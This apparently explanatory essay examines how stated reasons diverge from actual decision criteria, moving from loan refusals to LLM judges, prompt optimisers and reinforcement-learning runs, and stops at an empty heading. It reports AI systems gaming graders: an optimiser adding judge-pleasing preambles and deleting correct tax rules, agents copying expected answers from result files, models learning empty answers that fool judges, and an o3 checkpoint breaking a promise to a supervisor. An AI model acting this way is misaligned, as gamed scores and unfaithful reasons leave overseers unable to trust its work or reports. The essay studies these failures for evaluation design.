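# Stated reasons and actual criteria in automated proposal and approval systems

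## How a stated reason can differ from the criterion that decides

Automated proposal and approval systems use software to write a request, judge one, or explain the outcome to the person it affects. Lenders use them to score loan applications, freelancers use them to write bids for jobs, and AI developers use one language model to grade the work of another. All of these systems produce stated reasons. A stated reason, or rationale, is the justification that a person or program gives, in words or in a code, for a proposal or decision. People rely on stated reasons to choose between proposals, check that a decision was lawful, and work out what to do after a refusal. Relying on a stated reason makes sense only if it is related to what decided the case, and sometimes it is unrelated.

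Reasons enter the process at three points. The proposer, the person or model that puts something forward, makes a case for approval. The approver, who accepts or rejects the proposal, records a ground for the decision, often in a file that the proposer never sees. Then someone sends the person affected a notice. Different people or programs may write these texts for different readers, so one can be accurate while another is not. A loan officer might write "could not confirm salary" in the file and send the applicant a letter that cites only "credit policy". The proposer's case comes before the decision, so it cannot be a record of why the approver decided. The question there is whether the approver responded to the argument or to something else in the text.

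### A loan example

Suppose a bank's scoring model rejects an applicant who earns $48,000 a year and has held her job for eight months. The bank's letter gives "length of employment" as the reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes this phrase from the sample reasons in US credit regulations. The reason is plausible, since eight months is short and lenders care about steady work. Someone then reruns the application with eight years in the job instead of eight months, and the model still rejects it. When they restore the eight months and change only the applicant's ZIP code, the model approves it.

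A decision criterion is a feature of the case that changes the decision or its probability when it is changed and the rest is held fixed. Rerunning a case with one feature changed is a counterfactual test. For this applicant, the ZIP code is a criterion, and the rerun gives no sign that length of employment is one. Plausibility is how convincing a stated reason is to a reader, whether or not it is accurate, and the bank's letter is very plausible. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasons match the criteria that drove the decision, and the letter is not faithful.

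In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They rejected asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood a model well enough to tell whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation. They also rejected treating better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached them. They worried most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

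They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation, so it will depart from the model's reasoning on some input, and a single counterexample proves little. It should instead be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given use and kind of case, but nobody has settled how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still classes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, and the proxies they use instead can lead to different conclusions.

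The counterfactual test is one of those proxies, and it can miss real criteria or suggest false ones. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with less than a year in their job and also refuses anyone from certain ZIP codes. An applicant with both problems could fix either one and still get a refusal, so a tester who changes one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither counts. Language models can cause the opposite error. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A decision may therefore flip after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning, so a careful tester repeats the run and compares probabilities.

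### Four ways they come apart

Sometimes the reason comes after the decision. American legal realists such as Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn held that judges often work this way. In their view, as *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* describes it, a judge first prefers an outcome for reasons that have little to do with precedent, then searches earlier cases for a justification. Software makes this easy, since a language model can be given a verdict and asked for grounds. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) warns that a program given a person's choice and asked to write reasons for it can produce coherent, psychologically literate text without tracking why the person made that choice. A reason written afterwards can still be true, since the writer may know what happened. But if the same writer could have defended the opposite verdict equally well, the quality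 of the defence is no evidence of whether the stated reason is true.

People also sometimes give reasons that differ from what decided their choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a general theory of what plausibly causes a choice, so their answers are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. They conceded that some shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared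 people's accounts of how they chose among options such as homes to rent with models fitted to their choices. The accounts were often accurate, though accuracy varied a lot from person to person.

A stated reason can also be wrong because the form doesn't list the actual one. Lenders and agencies often record refusals as reason codes, standard categories that a clerk or program picks from a fixed list. If an applicant's ZIP code led to the refusal but the list only has entries such as "unable to verify income" and "no credit file", even an honest clerk has to choose the nearest entry. The fault lies with whoever built the list or the software around it. Barocas and colleagues note that the US sample form is not exhaustive. The regulation requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a denial, so a lender may write in a reason that is not on the form, if its system allows that.

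A stated reason can be true but incomplete. Some omissions are deliberate and sensible. A scoring model may use a very large number of features, and Barocas and colleagues observe that an explanation covering all of them would overwhelm the applicant, so lenders name a few. Courts also leave out reasons. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) imagines a judge who believes that either of two legal grounds would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers one, but two colleagues accept only the other, so the judge writes a unanimous opinion on the ground they accept. Schwartzman counts this opinion as sincere, because the judge believes everything in it, but not as fully candid, if candour means disclosing everything relevant. Omission can also deceive. Schwartzman repeats an old story in which persecutors rowed past Saint Athanasius on a river and, not recognising him, asked where the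 traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on without telling them who he was.

An incomplete reason can mislead an applicant about recourse, the changes she could make to turn a denial into an approval. If the letter cites only low income, when her short employment history would also have led to a denial, she may raise her income, reapply and be denied again.

Finally, the writer may fit the reason to whoever grades it. The grader is increasingly an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or approves another system's output. When freelancers win work based on these scores, or developers use them to adjust a model, wording that raises the scores spreads. Approved phrasing is wording that raises the chance of approval whether or not it is true of the case. Relying on it is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure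 was meant to track. This can happen without any intent to deceive if someone keeps the versions that scored well and discards the others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the problem as a mismatch of incentives. The user needs to understand how the system reached its answer, but a system built for plausibility succeeds whenever it convinces the user.

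### How a phrase stops informing

If half of 1,000 proposals are sound, and the phrase "independently audited" appears in 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, then 300 sound proposals and 100 unsound ones contain it. When an approver sees the phrase, the chance that the proposal is sound rises from 50% to 75%. The phrase's absence lowers the chance to 33%, because only 200 of the 600 proposals without it are sound.

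Suppose the approver starts to favour proposals that contain the phrase, and proposers notice. Some who had an audit but hadn't mentioned it now do. Some without an audit also start writing the phrase. Eventually it appears in 95% of proposals from those who had an audit and 95% from those who didn't.

| Stage | Sound proposals with the phrase | Unsound proposals with the phrase | Chance that a proposal with the phrase is sound |
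|---|---|---|---|
| Before proposers learn it | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 75% |
| Partway | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 57% |
| After everyone has learned it | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 50% |

The ratio between the two rates determines how much the phrase changes the odds that a proposal is sound. When the phrase appears in 60% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, it turns even odds into odds of three to one. When it appears in 95% of both, the odds don't change. An approver who still accepts every proposal with the phrase now lets through 475 unsound proposals, up from 100. The phrase still determines the approver's decisions as strongly as before. The approver could truthfully report "I approved it because it said the work was independently audited", but this accurate account of the decision wouldn't help anyone judge whether the proposal was sound.

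A phrase associated with sound proposals stops being associated with them once approval depends on it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, worked out a version for scoring formulas. Suppose a lender publishes a formula that gives each fact about an applicant a weight β. Applicants can inflate a fact by an amount *a*, at a cost of *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how hard that fact is to fake. Their best choice is to inflate it by β/*c*, which adds β²/*c* to the score. Doubling the weight on a fact therefore quadruples the false gain from it, so among facts that are equally hard to fake, those with the most weight distort the score most.

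In that model, the lender can repair the damage. Every applicant inflates their score by the same amount, so the lender can subtract that amount and predict correctly again, although applicants keep inflating their scores for no gain. This correction does not work for a phrase, which is either in the text or absent. Once everyone has written it, sound proposers cannot stand out by adding more of it. The phrase could keep its value if it were harder for unsound proposers to use than for sound ones, for example because the approver telephones the auditor.

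### Evidence, decoration or commitment

People who accept all of this still disagree about how useful stated reasons are. Some people consider them useful but imperfect evidence about a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a language model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. The average benefit is respectable, but it is less reassuring for someone who has a single refusal letter and cannot tell whether its explanation is misleading.

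Others regard reasons as decoration. Schauer (2008) reports that sophisticated lawyers tend to side with the realists and see the authorities cited in briefs and opinions as "scarcely more than a decoration". In AI research, Barez, Wu and colleagues come closest to this view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer is often a rationalisation. They propose a demanding test, which replaces a stated claim with its opposite and treats the claim as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. They would still keep the text for communication, provided nobody treats it as an explanation without further verification. The prediction results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view, that reasons carry no information at all, at least for the models and tasks that Mayne and colleagues tested.

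A third group treats a stated reason as a commitment that others can test and enforce, and cares less about what happened inside the system. Sherwin, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, notes that modern judges state reasons from which future outcomes "can and will be deduced". The bank's letter could work the same way. If eight months in a job is too short, the applicant can reapply after three years and hold the bank to that reason, and a regulator can look for people with eight months whom the bank approved, all without inspecting the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues lean toward this view when they recommend that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments and use them to audit and contest automated decisions.

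It is doubtful that this makes faithfulness much less important. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Schwartzman argues that citizens can scrutinise the grounds of a judgment only if judges state them sincerely. Critics of this view think that some insincerity protects the standing of the courts or helps win compliance with unpopular rulings. Enforcement also requires someone with access to many decisions and the power to reopen them, and reasons specific enough that later decisions could contradict them. A bank that writes "credit policy" commits itself to almost nothing, but if it writes "length of employment", others can compare the decision with those it made about other customers.

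## A contract-review optimiser that learned its judge's vocabulary

A prompt optimiser rewrites a language model's instructions, tests each version on a set of cases, and keeps the versions that score best. When an LLM judge supplies the scores, this process favours phrasing the judge approves of. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running such optimisers in production, mainly on contract and compliance review, and lists eleven ways the scores went wrong. The paper is one author's account of an internal system. Wahi could not release the system, so outsiders can't rerun the experiments. Every model used came from a single commercial family.

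In the compliance work, an agent (here a language model with instructions for one kind of review) reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a policy, extracts the offending words and writes a rationale. A human reviewer has already done the same for each clause. A program can compare the two decisions, and the extracts by counting shared words, but it can't tell whether two differently worded rationales make the same point, so Wahi used an LLM judge for that.

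### From a failed case to an accepted edit

Four models with different powers take part in each round. The Orchestrator runs the tests and is the only one that can change the agent's instructions. It sends failed cases to the Critic, which diagnoses the problem but is not allowed to suggest new wording. The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit, or patch, but can't test or apply it. The Orchestrator then runs mechanical checks on the patch, such as whether it stays within a limit on the number of edits. If the patch passes, an LLM judge called the Teacher grades whether the new rule would work on other cases, is concise and well structured, and is something the agent could carry out. The Orchestrator applies an approved patch, reruns the training cases, and undoes the patch if the results got worse.

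Wahi separated the Critic from the Optimizer because a single model could invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it had already chosen. The Teacher is separate from both, so the proposer never approves its own work.

The acceptance rule is short. Write *S* for the current instructions, *p* for the patch, and *S* ⊕ *p* for the instructions with the patch applied. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the patch passes the mechanical checks and 0 if it fails, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and *R* is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

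*M*(*p*) ∧ *T*(*p*) = 1

where ∧ means "and", and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The Teacher therefore can't override a failed mechanical check. The second condition also allows patches that make no measurable difference, since a tie is enough.

Wahi relies on this last step to measure correctness, because nobody can tell from reading a patch how the agent will behave under it. But LLM judges grade the rationales in the compliance suites and decide every case in the two contract suites, so *R* partly reflects what those judges accept.

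### The same preamble on every rationale

The judge of the compliance rationales gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. An edit by the Optimizer made the agent begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision, the share of its flagged defects that were real, did not change.

No earlier edit had pointed towards the judge's keywords. According to Wahi, copying vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than analysing contracts better, so the search found this method without being directed to it. The edit broke no rule and used no hidden information, and in the scores it looked the same as a large improvement in reasoning.

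For a lawyer reading the agent's output, a preamble on every finding was as uninformative as "independently audited" on every proposal.

Wahi also reports the opposite error. An agent and a human reviewer both flagged a revenue-target clause in a services agreement as invalid. The agent reasoned that the contractor can't deliver a revenue target because it doesn't control revenue. The reviewer reasoned that such a clause belongs in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent's rationale because it lacked a standard phrase.

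Giving too much weight to the standard phrase can produce both errors. Suppose a judge gives 40 points for sound reasoning and 60 for the phrase, with a pass mark of 50. A sound rationale without the phrase gets 40 and fails, while an empty rationale with the phrase gets 60 and passes. If sound reasoning is worth *a*, the phrase is worth *b* and the pass mark is *t*, both errors occur whenever *a* < *t* ≤ *b*. Moving the pass mark fixes only one of them, because at 40 the empty rationale still passes and at 70 the sound one still fails. A better remedy is to reduce the weight on the phrase, which is difficult when that weight is inside a language model whose stated task is to check for equivalent meaning.

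This makes the original 23.1% hard to interpret. Wahi calls the gain pure camouflage, and the flat precision supports that as far as finding defects goes. But if the judge had been failing sound rationales because they lacked a phrase, some of those that newly passed may have deserved to pass all along, and the true rate could have been well above 23.1% both before and after the edit. Checking this would require reading the rationales, or removing the preamble from the new ones and grading them again, and Wahi reports neither.

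Wahi also doesn't name the suite or say, in the main text or the appendices, how many cases the two percentages are based on. The seven compliance suites have between 9 and 19 cases each, and no whole number of passes in any of them comes to 23.1% or 80.0%. The first figure could be 3 out of 13 and the second 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, but a single set would need at least 65 cases to give both. Perhaps Wahi pooled several suites, or the judge graded rationales only for some of the clauses. If the set of graded cases changed between the two measurements, that could account for part of the rise. It's believable that the figure rose, but the exact size of the rise is less reliable.

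Optimisers also follow errors in the reference answers. Because of a software fault, Wahi's pipeline labelled some clauses as compliant even though the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the faulty label caused the report to be scored as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score went up.

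### Asking for the rationale before the score

An obvious response is to improve the judge, which Wahi tried on a separate task. A judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no gain in exact matches. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and required the judge to write its rationale before its score.

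| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

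Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five directories, or only three compared with the original rubric. Even if the new order corrected five ratings and made none wrong, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. The fall in average error also suggests an improvement, but Wahi ran each version only once.

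Most of the reference ratings also came from a model. Senior engineers rated 15 directories, and a model labelled the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings. The final prompt matched 80% of the ratings on a 15-directory tuning subset, apparently the same 15 that the engineers rated. If so, 12 of its matches were with the engineers' ratings and the other 16 were with the model's 39 labels, a match rate of 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which is likely, but the source of the labels may also matter. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

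A plausible explanation for the order effect is that most language models write from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. A judge that writes "4" first chooses the score without any written analysis, and the 4 can then influence its explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges that opened with one verdict reached the other in their explanation in at most 5.5% of comparisons. When the judge writes its analysis first, the analysis can affect the score. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports that one version of GPT-4 gave dialogues an average of 5.34 when it wrote reasons first and 3.26 when it scored first, although the reasons were similar.

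That study shows that order changes scores, but not which order gives better ones. Other results conflict with Wahi's. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that an essay-marking system gave more accurate scores and better rationales when it decided the score first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found that a judge agreed more closely with human annotations when it scored first. The benefit of explaining first may depend on the model. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation before the verdict, weaker judges often became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

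Even where agreement improves, the rationale may not have produced the score. The new order may simply have changed the judge's general severity. An accident in an early version of Wahi's loop shows how a shift in scores alone can reduce error. An edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, the judge stopped returning ratings in the expected format, and the testing software filled every gap with a 3. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The loop promoted the empty rubric, and only a human audit caught it. A change of order might similarly raise agreement just by moving a lenient judge's scores towards the middle.

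The model may also settle the verdict before it finishes the rationale. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of a text over many steps and in any order. Asking for the justification first raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 89.0%, yet the model fixed its verdict within the first few steps, well before the justification was complete. An ordinary model can't write its score early, but it may still have settled on one internally. A more direct test would be to edit the written rationale, hold the code fixed, and see whether the score changes. Wahi doesn't report such a test.

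In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter version of the same idea. Their judge first wrote notes quoting the texts, then had to score from those notes alone, without editing them. To test it, they padded one of two equivalent summaries with redundant sentences. When judges gave a direct verdict, 30% to 55% of their explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising detail. With locked notes, 15% to 26% did. When judges only worked through a list of criteria before deciding, the figure was 48% to 70%, so reasoning first did not by itself prevent this. The locked-notes judges also declared many more ties, which was usually the right answer for these pairs. The experiment covered five small open models and gave no confidence intervals.

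### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi concluded that an LLM judge should advise and that the final decision should rest on mechanical checks. The checks reject a patch if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. When a check rejects a patch, the Orchestrator returns the exact reason to the Optimizer. The stated reason is necessarily the actual one, because it is the rule that the patch broke.

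The rules that the Optimizer had received in advance were less accurate. Its written guidance allowed up to four edits and three examples per turn, but the checks allowed only two edits and one example. The checks could therefore reject a patch that followed the guidance, and Wahi traces two of the logged rejections to this mismatch. The Optimizer only had to retry, since it then learned the real limit. The consequences would be more serious for a loan applicant who followed published rules that differed from the lender's software.

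Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi's gates logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were patches that passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then made the agent worse. One took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%, which on the nine-case suite would be a fall from eight passes to three. Wahi doesn't give the total number of approved patches, so we can't calculate an error rate from these six. They show why the loop measures results after approval, since the Teacher grades the text of a patch without access to the agent's resulting behaviour.

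Wahi acknowledges another weakness. If the Teacher rejects a patch, the Optimizer can revise it in light of all earlier objections, for up to three attempts in total. This makes revision efficient, but it also teaches the Optimizer what this particular Teacher accepts. A patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or it may only match the Teacher's preferences more closely. Wahi's limit on retries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a model against a judge face the same problem over far more attempts.

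None of the 13 logged events concerned phrasing, and the mechanical checks probably wouldn't have stopped the preamble. An instruction to begin each rationale with certain terms adds no examples, requests no files and doesn't change the output format. The Teacher might have objected to it. Rerunning the cases would have favoured the instruction, because the same judge that rewarded the terms would have graded the new rationales.

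Held-out cases have a similar gap. Wahi sets aside some cases at the start, never shows them to the models that diagnose and edit, and records only the overall pass rate on them. This can expose an edit that memorises particular training cases. But a preamble that raises the judge's scores works just as well on unseen cases, so if the same judge grades the held-out cases, their score rises too. Wahi also holds out nothing from suites with fewer than 20 cases, which include every suite with graded rationales.

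On the largest suite, with 100 cases, the training score rose by 11.1 points (nine of 81 cases) and the held-out score by 10.5 (two of 19). Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of general improvement, but notes elsewhere that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moves the result by up to one case.

Small suites can inflate scores even when no judge is involved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran similar loops on tasks where a program could check each answer. Choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. With 16 cases for choosing between versions, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh cases by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 cases by 1 to 5. Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve complete runs. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 untouched cases removed the average bias, though single estimates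 were still off by about 6 points. Most of Wahi's suites are close to the smaller size, so their scores could drift upwards even if the optimiser hadn't learned the judge's vocabulary.

Wahi's most inventive safeguard is the canary, a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating. The first one was a mistake in a 47-case suite, where the reference answer required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed it because they had found files of earlier results and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on the suite, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. A perfect score on a suite with a canary now triggers an audit. This check wouldn't have caught the preamble, which raised the reasoning score to only 80%.

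A designer can also limit the weight of the judge's grade. In the contract-compliance task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a program checks the list of violations and the overall verdict, and an LLM judge's grade for the rationales has a weight of 0.3. This limits how much approved phrasing can raise the total score, but the limit is fairly high. A jump from 23.1% to 80.0% on the rationales alone would add 17 points to the total.

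Another option is to grade the finished work with a judge that was not used during optimisation. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimised instructions for answering Swiss law exam questions against either a lenient judge or a strict one, then swapped the judges. Instructions tuned to the strict judge included invented legal jargon and advice about particular cases, and gained between 1.0 and 5.8 points with the lenient judge. Those tuned to the lenient judge were more general and gained between 3.5 and 12.1 points with the strict one. Because every gain at least partly survived the swap, the optimiser had learned more than one judge's quirks. It is harder to tell whether it had learned to produce better legal answers, because all the scores came from these two judges, and any wording that both reward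 would have counted as an improvement.

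## Training runs in which models learn what a judge accepts

Reinforcement learning can give a model tens of thousands of attempts to satisfy a judge. The model answers a batch of problems, the judge scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask an LLM judge to compare it with a reference answer. Some judges accept answers that contain no work, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

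Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth is just "Thought process:", which the judge accepts by mistake. The training algorithm receives only the scores, so it makes "Thought process:" more likely. The model then writes it more often, the judge accepts it more often, and the algorithm reinforces it again. Nobody has to intend this, since the model can produce the first empty answer by chance.

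*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned by accident what its judge would accept. The run collapsed unexpectedly, although the judge was about ten times the size of the model. The collapse led to wider tests, which showed that a single punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces reasoning could fool many judges.

### Counting the rewarded empty answers

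A judge may have many such flaws, and a model won't necessarily find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would exploit first. For each kind of empty answer they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

*N* is the number of answers the model writes per step, *p* is the share of them that are of this kind, and *f* is how often the judge wrongly accepts that kind. Both *p* and *f* can be measured before training starts.

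Each step in Lyu and colleagues' runs had 32 problems with 8 answers each, so *N* was 256. If the model writes "Thought process:" in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.10, or about one rewarded empty answer per step and about 300 over 300 steps. They calculated this total rather than observing it in a training run, and used it as a minimum when choosing judges to train against, because a model had begun exploiting a deliberately broken judge after about 300 accepted answers. In their main runs, no kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took over. Their timing formula predicts that a kind of answer with an exposure of 1 would take over at around step 280, close to the end of training.

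The small, 1.5-billion-parameter model practised on maths problems with whole-number answers. On its own, it hardly ever wrote empty answers, with only 19 of 174,760 responses falling into any of the 14 kinds that the researchers tracked. The researchers therefore added empty answers before the reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by empty ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model.

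Empty answers took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of empty answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that kind in 6 runs, and the model's habits alone identified it in 2.

Six more runs tested the calculation more strictly. Each model had only two planted kinds, chosen so that exposure and one of the two factors gave different predictions. The table shows one run for each pair.

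| Planted answers | Share of model's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | First takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Bare claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | |
| Bare claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | |

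In the first pair, the claim of a proof fooled the judge more easily, but the model wrote it too rarely for this to matter. Exposure correctly predicted the first winner in all six runs. Every takeover also happened within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance, though always earlier than their central estimate.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs, the other planted answer later replaced it. The algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem, so once most of them are "{", another answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than "{". An audit of the starting model can therefore miss the phrase that dominates at the end.

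Blocking an exploit didn't remove the problem either. In each of four runs, a rule rejected one kind of empty answer, and another kind replaced it. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four runs. The failed prediction was for a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge was already accepting 26% of the model's answers overall, so the notice did little better than an average answer.

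### Why hard problems make it worse

All 12 exploited runs used problems that the original model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. The training algorithm measures how much better an answer scored than the rest of its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers, the algorithm gives each accepted one a weight, called its advantage, of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

This comes to about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. An accepted empty answer therefore changes the model much more on a hard problem than on an easy one, where honest answers also earn rewards. On easy problems, some kinds with exposures as high as 9.4 never took over, so relying on exposure alone would have produced false alarms. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which might explain part of the difference.

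A model trained to justify proposals is most likely to learn to give empty assurances in cases where it can't produce a good argument.

The study has a major limitation as evidence about real training, because the researchers had to plant the empty answers and knew which kinds to look for. In their runs, exposure predicted which of these known kinds a small model would exploit first. A developer with a larger model would first have to think of the right candidates. Exposure was also only slightly better than the judge's error rate at predicting which kinds would be exploited at all. It ranked an exploited kind above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the error rate.

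### Phrases attached to real answers

The calculation covers answers that are nothing but approved phrasing. It would miss a phrase added to a real answer, such as the preamble that took Wahi's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general description, in which the judge's score is the sum of three parts:

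score = true quality + bias + noise

If two answers are equally good but one contains a phrase the judge favours, the judge scores that one higher, and training reinforces the phrase along with everything else in the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists self-certification, where an answer vouches for itself, as one such bias. It cites an earlier report of models that added long self-evaluations and fooled the judges grading them.

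*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained on medical and science questions, where a judge marks each answer against a list of criteria. Grading by a stronger judge showed that the models were learning to satisfy the first judge without writing better answers. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step made it harder for the models to do this. That should help when a phrase satisfies one particular criterion, but probably less when the judge rewards the phrase regardless of the criterion.

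### Learning to follow the grader

A model might learn that a certain phrase scores well. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary tests, and both look like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wanted.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterfactual test of a model's beliefs. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks for one coding style, while the company's leadership insists on the opposite. The other set swaps these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it has learned the grader rewards, its belief about the grader is one of its decision criteria.

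They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

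They also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

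The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents had their main effect when they described a grader that rewards honesty. In that case the model kept its promises, and a developer who saw only that behaviour might conclude that the model was honest.

The model's written reasoning only partly reflected this behavior. On the researchers' targeted tests, the model at the early and late stages mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so it took at least some of those actions without mentioning a grader. These results come from one training run and don't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

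### Formulaic reasons without a judge

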